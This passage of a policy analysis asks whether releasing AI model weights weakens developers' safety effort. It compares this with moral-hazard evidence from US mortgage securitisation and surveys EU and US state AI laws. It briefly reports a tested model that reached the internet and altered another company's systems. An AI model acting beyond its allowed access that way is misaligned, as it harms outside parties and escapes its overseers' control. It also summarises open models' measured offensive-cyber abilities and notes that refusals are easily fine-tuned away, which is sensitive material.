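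It is harder to tell whether differences in money are a selection effect or a result of open release. A firm may do little safety work because it was already poor, or partly because giving its model away left it short of money. A study that compared only firms with equal budgets would miss the second effect. Some open-weight developers, however, are very rich. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), suggests that perhaps only firms with other lucrative businesses will be willing to give frontier models away.

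A developer's country is hard to separate from how it releases models, because many of the leading open-weight models come from China and most of the leading API-only models come from the United States. If DeepSeek published fewer test results than Anthropic, the cause could be different laws, customers or commercial pressures. Comparing DeepSeek's models with Google's Gemma models would help, because both are open-weight and the method of release could not explain a large gap between them.

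Developers also choose which models to release openly. According to the commentary in AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models, and Meta, after years of championing open models, suggested it might keep its most capable future models closed. If developers openly release mainly their weaker models, even someone comparing models within one firm could mistake a difference in capability for a difference in care.

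In the small model, having a weaker AI model and having less money can reduce a developer's effort by the same amount but have opposite effects on harm. A developer with s = 0.6, lasting safeguards and no later correction chooses an effort of 0.6, which leaves a harm of 40. If its AI model could do only half as much harm, it would choose an effort of 0.3, leaving a harm of 35. If instead every level of effort cost twice as much, it would also choose 0.3, but the harm would be 70. A regulator might reasonably ignore low effort when it results from a weaker AI model, but not when it results from a lack of money.

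### Whether a weaker model needs less testing

Whether weaker models can explain the gap depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured this for hacking and other computer-security skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs each open-weight model with the earlier closed model it most nearly matched and counts the months between their releases.

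On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. The testers also used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

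UK AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. These figures cover only computer security, and the testers think they may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because they did not tune their set-up for them. For AI abilities more generally, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months, based on outside data.

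A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, before that deadline. Outside testing therefore doesn't always require open weights, although the way the model was hosted meant the testers could run only a selection of their tests.

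| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones": average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones": complete attacks in 10 attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| ExploitBench: overall score | 24% | 32% | Not stated |
| ExploitBench: flaws used to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

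ExploitBench consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The most serious result is that an attacker can run any code they choose, which can give them control of the target. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern in separate tests, where Kimi K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the hardest challenges.

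These tests measured ability, so they cannot show how much safety work Moonshot did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but the testers had switched off the American closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show whether Kimi K3's safeguards were weaker.

Weaker models probably need less testing in some cases. Bengio and colleagues reported in January 2025 that experts broadly agreed that open release should be judged by its marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend simplified tests for models well below the frontier and the most intensive tests for models that exceed it. Anthropic's Amodei wants mandatory testing for capable models but has welcomed proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models developed by start-ups and universities.

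But being weaker than the best closed model is a poor reason to skip tests. The best closed models are normally used with filters and monitoring, so the right comparison is with what a misuser could already obtain. GLM-5.2 might add a good deal to what an attacker can use, even if it adds little to what the strongest closed models can do with their safeguards off.

A weak model can also succeed if the attacker keeps trying. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. If that were its true success rate and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so repeated attempts need not be expensive. But ten attempts are too few to establish the success rate. The simulated network also had no defenders, and failed attacks on a real company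 might alert its staff.

The developer also has to test a model to find out whether it is weak. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai reported in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score, and held back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing. Z.ai had made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, so a developer can't assume that a modest update adds only modest dangers.

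The lag behind the frontier therefore justifies less testing only for models that are well behind, and only after a basic check of their abilities. The fairest comparison for the leading open-weight models is with the tests that closed developers ran a few months earlier on models of similar ability. If an open-weight developer tested much less than that, the lag would not explain the difference.

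### What each view predicts

Comparing open-weight and API-only models from the same developer removes differences in country, money and experience. The models should also have similar abilities, for the reasons above. Even then, finding no difference would not prove that the release method has no effect, because moral hazard might reduce safety effort by about as much as irreversibility raises it.

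Another test is how a developer treats its own hosted service, where it keeps control of the model. A firm that protects its service well but does little to make its weights safe is probably responding to incentives, while one that neglects both may be careless or short of money. Hosting can also blur the comparison, since a developer that earns money from a model online has a reason to make the underlying weights safe too.

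| View | Between developers | Within one developer | On a developer's own hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release weakens care | Open-weight developers do less safety work, even compared with API-only developers of similar size, country and model capability | The developer does less work on its open-weight models than on equally capable API-only models | The developer protects the service well, even if it has done little to make the weights safe |
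| Open release raises care | Open-weight developers do more work before release; API-only developers do more of theirs afterwards | The developer tests a model more thoroughly if it plans to publish the weights | The service benefits from the extra work on the weights; models available only on the service get less testing before launch and more correction later |
| The developer matters more | Any gap mostly disappears among developers of similar size, country and model capability | The developer does about the same work on equally capable models, whatever the method of release | Careful developers protect their services well and careless ones protect them badly, in line with their work on the weights |

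## What the lending studies found, and whether they carry over

Much of the evidence that firms take less care over things they can pass on to others comes from mortgage lending in the United States before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Investors bought less than 30% of subprime lending (loans to borrowers with poor credit) in 1995 and over 80% in 2006, according to *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007). Economists have disagreed about whether these sales made lenders careless. The conditions under which sales had this effect matter for open weights, because publishing a model resembles selling a loan in only some ways.

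### How a lender sells a mortgage

A mortgage lender can gather two kinds of information about an applicant. Hard information, such as a credit score, is easy to record and pass on. Soft information, such as a loan officer's impression of why the applicant once missed some payments, is difficult for anyone else to verify. The lender earns a fee if it approves the loan.

Over the next few months, the lender may sell the loan to an investment bank, or to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies that the US government sponsors to buy mortgages. The buyer pools many loans and sells investors the right to share in the borrowers' payments, which is known as securitisation. If borrowers stop paying, the loss falls on the investors or on whoever guaranteed the payments.

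Investors judge the loans by the hard information, so a lender that plans to sell a loan may gain nothing from collecting soft information as well, though it would have good reason to do so if it planned to keep the loan. Suppose a carefully checked loan is worth 98 to an investor, an unchecked one is worth 95, and the checks cost 1. Checking is worthwhile overall, because it adds 3 in value. But if investors cannot tell which loans were checked, they may pay 95 for all of them. A careful lender then makes 94 and a careless one 95, so lenders stop checking. *Originate-to-distribute Model and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Purnanandam, 2011) points out that this can happen even when investors are not naive. In the example, they pay exactly what the unchecked loans are worth.

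Selling loans can also lead to adverse selection, in which a lender checks its borrowers properly but keeps the good loans and sells the bad ones. Sold loans could then do worse than kept ones without any moral hazard. Comparing the two could also miss moral hazard that does exist. A lender that expected to sell most of its loans might check none of them, and the sold and kept loans would then do equally badly.

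### The credit score of 620

To get round this problem, the 2010 version of Keys and colleagues' study looked for a point at which loans suddenly became easier to sell. They chose a score of 620 on FICO, the standard American credit score, which falls between 500 and 800 for nearly everyone. They argued that investors, as a rule of thumb, were wary of loans to people who scored below 620. A borrower who scores 620 is almost exactly as likely to repay as one who scores 619, so if lenders checked both equally carefully, loans just above the line should default slightly less often than those just below it.

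Keys and colleagues had data on more than one million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold. Their main results concern low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little or no proof of income. Investors held more than twice as many of these loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it, and the team found that the loans above the line defaulted more often. On average, about 5% of loans defaulted within two years, and the gap was 10–25% of that figure, or roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

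An early draft also covers full-documentation loans, for which lenders had proof of the borrower's income and assets. The number of these loans sold doubled at a score of 600, but Keys and colleagues found no significant difference in defaults. We would expect this result under moral hazard if investors could learn most of what they needed from the paperwork, since lenders would have less soft information to neglect.

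Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that defaults jump at a credit score of 620 but think the cause was instructions to lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give applicants above 660 a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance, and the two companies built the cutoffs into software that most lenders used. Both companies still bought loans to people below 620, so lenders may have checked these people more carefully whether or not they expected to sell the loan.

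A simplified version of Bubb and Kaufman's model shows that such a cutoff can make sense even for a lender that keeps every loan. Suppose each default costs the lender 100, and a detailed check costs 2 and exposes half of the applicants who would default. The check pays for itself only if the applicant's chance of default is at least 4%, because 4% × 50% × 100 = 2. The lender therefore checks everyone just on the riskier side of this line, and about 2% of the borrowers it accepts there default. It checks nobody just on the safer side, where about 4% default, so the borrowers with slightly better scores default about twice as often.

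The two explanations imply different patterns in the share of loans that lenders sell. If defaults jump at 620 because loans above the line are easier to sell, the share sold should jump there too. Keys and colleagues could not check this because their main data left out loans that lenders kept. Bubb and Kaufman used records of both sold and kept loans, from a source that covers over half of outstanding US mortgages. The table gives their results for loans made between 2003 and 2007, in percentage points. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy loans only up to a size limit, so private firms bought nearly all of the larger ones.

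| Loans | Credit score | Jump in default rate | Jump in share of loans sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the size limit | 620 | 3.3 | −0.6 |
| Within the size limit | 660 | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Above the size limit | 620 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Above the size limit | 660 | 3.2 | No significant jump |

For loans within the size limit, the default rate just below 620 was 23.2%, so a rise of 3.3 points is an increase of about 14%. This is within the range that Keys and colleagues found, although the two teams measured default differently. But the share of loans sold barely changed. In 2008 and 2009, after private firms had almost stopped buying mortgages, the number of loans and the default rate still jumped at 620.

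The number of loans sold can double at a credit score of 620 even if lenders are no more likely to sell any given loan. If a lender approves 40 of 100 applicants at 619 and 80 of 100 at 620, and sells 90% of the loans in each group, it sells 36 loans at 619 and 72 at 620. Bubb and Kaufman illustrated this problem by repeating the analysis with only the loans that lenders had kept. There were about 41% more of these loans just above 620 than just below it, and their default rate was 6.5 percentage points higher. The original study's reasoning would imply that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

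### The replies

Keys and colleagues anticipated the objection that lenders used 620 for their own reasons. They tested it with laws against predatory lending that Georgia and New Jersey passed in 2002 and 2003 and soon weakened. They argued that these laws made loans harder to sell, so if loan sales caused the gap in defaults, the gap should shrink while the laws were in force. The gap did fall, but from about zero to a negative number. Under their theory, it should have fallen from a positive number to zero. Bubb and Kaufman add that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and that the share of loans sold did not fall in either state.

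Keys and his coauthors, who wrote the original study, also replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one for loans sold to private buyers. In their view, only private buyers used the 620 rule, so combining the markets hid its effect. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, because 18% of the loans within the size limit belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to a private buyer at another. They also found jumps in defaults among loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned.

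Three of the original four authors then used data on both sold and bank-held loans. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) report that securitisation did affect how lenders screened low-documentation subprime borrowers, through both the share of loans sold and the time each sale took. The sooner a lender sells a loan, the less time it bears the risk of default. Bubb and Kaufman measured this time and found almost no change at 620 for loans within the size limit. Lenders sold the larger loans about three weeks sooner above 620, but only 0.63% of those loans defaulted during the extra three weeks, compared with 31.2% in total.

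Studies that look only at low-documentation loans also partly select loans by the outcome they measure, because asking for less proof of income is itself a way of checking less. When Bubb and Kaufman analysed full-documentation loans separately, defaults also jumped at a credit score of 620. This weakens the claim that the effect was confined to loans for which soft information mattered.

Bubb and Kaufman probably have the stronger argument about the cutoff. Lenders clearly had instructions to treat people on either side of 620 differently, so the jump in defaults there cannot cleanly measure the effect of selling loans. Lenders may still have been careless, though. They sold about 91% of the loans within the size limit, at nearly the same rate on both sides of the cutoff. If such easy sales made lenders careless about everyone, comparing borrowers at 619 and 620 would not reveal it.

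### When banks could no longer sell

Purnanandam's study avoids the cutoff problem. In mid-2007, the market for resold mortgages froze, leaving banks with many loans they had made in order to sell. Later defaults on these banks' own books therefore give some indication of the loans' quality.

Purnanandam followed 771 banks from the third quarter of 2006 to the first quarter of 2008. He compared the third of banks that had lent the most for resale, relative to their existing mortgages, with the third that had lent the least. At the start, both groups were writing off similar shares of their mortgages. By the end, the write-off rate had risen about fivefold in the first group and two- to threefold in the second.

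To check whether the heavy sellers simply had riskier customers, Purnanandam paired 180 of them with banks that sold less but were in the same state and size group, and whose borrowers had similar incomes and debt-to-income ratios. In this group, a bank whose lending for resale was one standard deviation higher had a mortgage default rate about 0.45 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about a third of the typical bank's rate. When he also matched banks on the interest rates they charged, the difference was 0.38 points.

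Defaults depend on house prices and luck as well as on how carefully banks check borrowers, so Purnanandam also looked for a more direct sign of effort. A bank that investigates each applicant should charge different rates to people who look the same on paper, because it learns which are riskier. After adjusting for recorded differences between borrowers, he found that rates varied 17–28% less, by one measure, at banks that sold more loans than at banks that sold fewer. This suggests that the heavy sellers learned less about individual borrowers.

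The data on borrowers lacked credit scores and gave interest rates only for expensive loans. Banks also chose how much to sell, so those that sold heavily may have differed from the others in ways that Purnanandam could not match. If the remaining buyers took the best loans, the unsold loans would have been worse than the average loan made for resale, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, the results from the matched banks and from the interest rates agree, and neither depends on the 620 cutoff.

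The effect was also concentrated among banks with little capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. Banks funded mainly by deposits that customers could withdraw on demand did not make excessively risky loans, even if they sold many of their loans. Purnanandam suggests that the threat of withdrawals kept their managers careful. So among banks that sold many loans, how carefully they lent depended on what else they stood to lose.

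### How buyers protect themselves

By contrast, *Securitization without adverse selection* (Benmelech, Dlugosz and Ivashina, 2012) found that corporate loans securitised through collateralised loan obligations (CLOs) before 2005 performed no worse than comparable loans that were not. CLOs are funds that buy parts of syndicated loans, in which several lenders join to fund one company, and sell investors a share of the repayments. Benmelech and colleagues argue that the arrangements that align those lenders' interests also protect the CLO.

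Lenders and CLOs also tend to deal with each other repeatedly. *Bankruptcy and Restructuring Outcomes of CLO held Loans* reports that, since the financial crisis, more than 85% of the loans in an average CLO have come from lead banks that the fund's managers had traded with in the previous five years. A bank that sold bad loans to such a customer would risk losing future sales.

Mortgage buyers had protections too. According to Bubb and Kaufman, buyers audited loans, required lenders to guarantee that the loans met agreed standards, and could make a lender buy back any that did not. Some contracts let a lender sell only a randomly chosen part of its loans, so it still had to care about the quality of all of them. Fannie Mae stopped buying from New Century, a large subprime lender, in March 2007. Such measures may help explain why there was no similar crisis after 1993, when buyers securitised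 about 65% of new US mortgage lending, almost as much as the 68% in 2006.

These protections did not always work. Lenders typically guaranteed a loan for the first 90 days, yet Purnanandam still found worse loans at the banks that had lent most for resale. Some penalties also came years too late. The crisis was over by the time Bank of America agreed to pay investors $8.5 billion over loans made by Countrywide, a lender it had acquired.

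### Keeping a share of the risk

After the crisis, Congress tried to give sellers a reason to care about loans after selling them. Section 941 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires firms that securitise mortgages, or the lenders that made the loans, to keep a 5% stake in them.

A share this small may have little effect. In the simple model introduced earlier, a seller that bore 5% of the loss would choose an effort of 0.05, which would reduce expected harm only from 100 to 95.

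The seller's incentive to prevent defaults depends on which 5% it keeps. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans of 1 unit each, and 4 borrowers default and repay nothing. A seller that kept 5% of every loan would lose 0.2 units. A seller that agreed to absorb the first 5 units of loss would lose all 4, and each default it prevented would save it a whole unit. But if that seller expected 10 defaults, preventing one would save it nothing, because it would still lose 5 units.

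Some evidence that retention works comes from sellers that kept a share by choice. Keeping bad loans costs a bank more than keeping good ones, so a bank can signal that its loans are good by keeping more of them. Begley and Purnanandam (2016), in *Design of Financial Securities*, studied private mortgage deals from the years before the crisis and found evidence consistent with this signalling. That evidence is of little help in judging a compulsory 5% share, because when every seller must keep the same share, keeping it no longer distinguishes a good seller from a bad one. The case for the rule then depends on whether 5% is enough to make sellers check more carefully, which evidence from voluntary deals cannot settle.

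For an open-weight developer, the nearest equivalents to a lender keeping loans on its books are bearing legal liability for part of the harm its model causes, or running a hosted service whose customers might leave if the model behaved badly.

### Where open weights differ from loans

Screening a borrower is most like testing a model before release. Safety training has no close equivalent in lending, because a lender chooses among borrowers but does little to change them. The table lists four differences between selling a loan and publishing weights that affect how far the lending evidence applies.

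| | Sold mortgage | Open-weight model | Does the difference make moral hazard more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Investors pay, and can offer a careless lender less | Usually free | Partly: a careless developer has no price to lose, but also earns no fee for each copy |
| Who bears the loss | Mainly the buyer or a guarantor | Often people who never used the model | It makes neglect more likely, but among API-only developers too |
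| Changes after transfer | The lender's choice of borrower is final | Users can retrain the model and remove its safeguards | Yes |
| Outside checks | Buyers cannot recover what the lender failed to learn | Anyone can test the model | No: less likely, for faults that tests can find |

A lender known for bad loans can expect buyers to pay less for its next batch. A model that is free to download has no price to lower if its developer is careless, although businesses can still choose a rival's model. Prices also gave lenders only a weak incentive to be careful. Borrowers with credit scores just above 620 had a default rate 3.3 percentage points higher than those just below, but Bubb and Kaufman found that lenders charged them only about 0.06 percentage points more in interest.

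Charging nothing for the weights also removes one incentive to cut safety checks short. A strict lender pays for its checks and loses the fee from every applicant it turns away, whereas a developer that gives its weights away loses no sales of them by testing for another month. It may still hurry if a rival is about to publish a similar model, or if it hopes the release will attract investors or staff.

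Users can change a model after they receive it, which makes it harder to hold the developer responsible. A large mortgage buyer can judge a lender by how many of its loans default and stop dealing with a bad one, but when an altered model causes harm, it may be unclear whether the developer or the person who altered it was at fault. Safeguards that users can remove are also less valuable, as in the small model. On the other hand, a business that downloads a model can add its own filters, while an investor cannot screen a borrower again after the lender has paid out the money. A developer may do less if it expects its business users to add filters.

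### Buyers and strangers

In the example of the checked loan, both sides would gain if the lender could prove that it had made the checks. The checks would add 3 to the loan's value and cost 1, leaving 2 for the two sides to share. This gives lenders and investors a reason to agree on audits, guarantees and retained shares. They can therefore partly solve the problem of moral hazard towards a buyer themselves.

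Harm to people outside the transaction is different. Suppose a developer could spend $1 on tests that would save them $3. Neither the developer nor the person who downloads the model gains from the tests, so neither has a reason to ask for a contract that requires them. The people who would gain are not a party to the release and may not know about it. Economists call such harm an externality, and reducing it usually takes a law, a court or public pressure.

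API-only developers have this problem too, because a stranger harmed through their models has no contract with them either. Releasing the weights can still make the problem worse if it lowers the chance that the developer will have to pay. But for a disaster that cost more than the company could pay, this effect may be small. If courts were equally likely to hold the company responsible whether or not it had released the weights, its exposure would be the same. A lender's exposure changes far more, since it bears nearly all of the loss on a loan it keeps and may bear very little on one it sells.

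The lending studies apply best to ordinary faults that hurt the businesses using a model, such as wrong answers to customers. These businesses resemble loan buyers because they bear some of the losses and can switch to another developer. The studies apply less well to attacks that use a downloaded model, because the attacker wants the harm and the victims had no say in choosing the model.

### What outsiders can check

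Anyone who downloads a model can test it, whereas an investor usually can't find out later what a loan officer would have learned from an interview. If lenders neglected mainly what investors couldn't see, as Keys and colleagues believe, open-weight developers should be most careful about faults that outsiders can find. API-only developers would have more room for neglect, because outsiders can't examine their models as thoroughly. The usual analogy with lending overlooks this difference. But the evidence for Keys and colleagues' view is weak, since Bubb and Kaufman found similar jumps in defaults among loans with full and low documentation.

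Outsiders also cannot easily tell from the weights alone which documents a developer removed from the training data, which tests it skipped or what its staff were worried about. These are the nearest equivalents of soft information, and a developer could neglect them under either kind of release. A mortgage buyer can audit a loan and send it back, but by the time outsiders find a serious fault in published weights, the developer can no longer withdraw them.

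Reputation is likely to matter more to a firm that publishes a new model every few months than to a group that publishes a single model and then closes. A scandal over one of the firm's models could put people off the next, which puts it in a similar position to a bank that sells to the same CLO managers year after year.

The dispute over the 620 cutoff could easily recur in studies of AI developers. A safety framework might call for more thorough tests on models above a certain level of ability, and developers might keep most of those models behind an API. API-only models would then go through more tests than open-weight ones, even if no developer tested a model less because it planned to publish the weights. A researcher would need to compare models on the same side of the threshold to avoid mistaking the framework's effect for moral hazard.

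## How much of the downstream cost an open-weight developer still bears

An AI developer suffers from the misuse of its model only if a court or regulator makes it pay, or if customers, investors or staff leave, whereas a lender that keeps a mortgage automatically loses money when the borrower defaults. Open release creates moral hazard only if these pressures are weaker on developers that publish their weights than on API-only developers.

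### Lawsuits and licences

The victim of an attack or accident involving an AI model can usually sue the developer for negligence. The victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Both requirements apply however the model was released, but causation is harder to prove against an open-weight developer, because there may be no record of what the model did and the developer can blame whoever altered it.

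The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which covers the most powerful AI models, still lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. API-only developers can make the same argument, but it is more useful to a developer whose model someone else has changed.

Developers also try to limit their liability by contract. Common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, provide the work "as is" and disclaim liability, and API terms of service usually include similar disclaimers. These terms bind only the people who accept them. They may protect a developer against a claim from a business whose chatbot gave bad advice, but not against one from a hospital that suffers a cyberattack, because the hospital never agreed to them.

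A licence can also forbid harmful uses, but the developer may be unable to enforce the ban. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic can suspend the access of unauthorised users such as the People's Liberation Army, as noted in the AI Frontiers commentary.

Legislators could also reduce liability for both kinds of developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Both open-weight and API-only developers could meet those conditions.

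### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company becomes a provider when it first offers such a model in the EU, whether through an API or as a free download, and it is still the provider if it uploads the weights to another company's site. The Act does treat some open models differently.

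Under EU law, providers must keep technical documentation, including their test results, and give it to regulators on request. They must also give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, exempts providers of open-source models from the requirements to keep documentation and inform other firms. A provider outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there if its model qualifies.

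An API-only developer must therefore be ready to show regulators its test results, while the developer of a comparable open-source model does not have to. Article 53 does not require either developer to run any particular test, but a developer that never has to show regulators its results has one less reason to test well.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Banning commercial use would disqualify the model, as would requiring firms above a certain number of users to get a separate licence, but narrow safety restrictions are acceptable. The developer also cannot charge for the model, but it can sell optional services alongside it, so it could probably give the weights away, earn money from a hosted service and keep the exemption.

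The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which include those with the most advanced capabilities. The Commission presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Even if the model is open source, its provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The provider cannot avoid these duties by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because the classification depends on what the model can do.

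*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary safety measures that providers can follow to show that they comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, so it encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. A provider that does not follow the code must show that it complies in some other way and may face more requests from regulators for information and for access to test the model.

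Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Because the test is only indicative, one could argue that removing refusals still changes the systemic risk enough to make someone a provider. But if the test is decisive, whoever uploads the altered model has none of a provider's duties, and the original developer remains the only provider.

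The Commission justifies the one-third test by saying that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals. If regulators read the rule that way, the developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk would have to plan for modified copies in its risk assessment.

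An API-only developer may have more responsibility for modifications than an open-weight developer when a customer fine-tunes its model through an API. The developer usually keeps control of the weights, which the Commission regards as an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so the developer might count as the modifier.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to add safeguards or recall a model, though a recall would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

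### US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, which they define as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text of California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no exemption for open weights. Under that law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. New York and Illinois define "deploy" in almost the same way.

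Under the California law, every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

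| Rules | When they apply | Lighter duties for open models? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most general-purpose models | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Yes, less documentation if the model is free and open source | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Same | No | Same |
| California | Now | No | $1 million per violation |
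| New York | From January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | From January 2027; frameworks and outside audits from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The state laws can still affect the two kinds of release differently. One type of incident developers must report is unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. If a thief altered a closed model and someone died as a result, the developer would have to report it. An open-weight developer usually permits anyone to alter the model, so the same death might not fall into this category. The developer would still have to report the death if it were part of a catastrophe or resulted from a loss of control over the model.

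These laws may also leave no developer responsible for altered copies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them do not count as frontier developers under New York law. They therefore don't have to publish a safety framework or report incidents.

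The size limits may matter more than the method of release. Crowell &amp; Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Fines for breaking the rules on safety frameworks and incident reports apply only to developers above the revenue limit. If open-weight developers tend to be smaller, they will escape these fines more often, but so will small API-only developers.

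The laws probably do more to make large developers document their safety work than to make them pay for harm. Only a state's attorney general can enforce them (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*), so victims have to rely on ordinary lawsuits. Each developer also writes its own framework and can be fined for failing to follow it, so it may be cautious about what it promises. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers, but the auditor checks compliance with the law, which sets no minimum number or difficulty of tests.

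### Should federal reviews cover open weights?

In 2026 the Trump administration began a voluntary safety review of powerful AI models. The review "apparently" excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), though the government has published little about the review. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on open models.

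MacCarthy objects that publishing a model's weights does not make the model less dangerous. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, an API-only model. While an outside company was testing it, the model reached the internet through a faulty set-up and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that Meta should have to test 1.2 as rigorously as 1.1. The federal review apparently excludes open-weight models, so a developer could avoid it by publishing its weights.

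A review of an open-weight model's safeguards can include an adversarial fine-tuning test, and the developer can still act on the result by withholding the weights. Opponents call such reviews pointless because attackers can remove the safeguards, and this is a better reply to them than MacCarthy's. MacCarthy argues that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, by fine-tuning it or by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The comparison is weak because a closed model's developer can refuse suspicious fine-tuning jobs and block accounts that collect answers in bulk.

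The two sides also disagree about what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy would ban it and enforce the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon. Critics say that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would mainly stop law-abiding users. MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach companies and computers abroad, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate on this. A ban would probably deter casual users more than determined attackers.

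Testing is less disputed. The commentary in AI Frontiers, which opposes most restrictions on open models, accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release and share the findings with bodies such as CAISI. If reviews covered only API-only models, those models might receive more outside testing because of the rule rather than because of moral hazard.

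### Do open developers escape liability or face more of it?

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that uncertain liability rules put open developers at a disadvantage, because they cannot control how people use their models and so cannot easily comply. By contrast, some critics of open release believe that developers escape responsibility for what people do with their weights.

The critics get some support from the EU exemption, from the rule that most people who modify a model do not become its provider, and from the apparent gap in the federal review. But the EU's systemic-risk rules and the three state laws contain no general exemption for open weights. The AI Frontiers commentary notes that courts have held developers liable for software that helped people pirate music and films, and that authorities have pursued the operators of cryptocurrency mixers, services that hide where money came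 from, for money laundering. Releasing their tools to the public did not protect these developers, but the commentary presents them as makers of tools for unlawful use. A general-purpose AI model has many lawful uses, so the cases may be poor guides to how a court would treat one.

The claim that open developers face a heavier burden also has mixed support. The August 2025 commentary criticized several states, including California and New York, for seeking to make developers liable for misuse by third parties. The frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois later adopted impose no such liability. An open-weight developer can write a framework, test its model and publish the results before release, just as an API-only developer can. It has to report a critical safety incident only once it learns of one. The EU's rules on systemic risk are harder for an open-weight developer to meet,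 because it must keep reducing risks in copies it cannot change.

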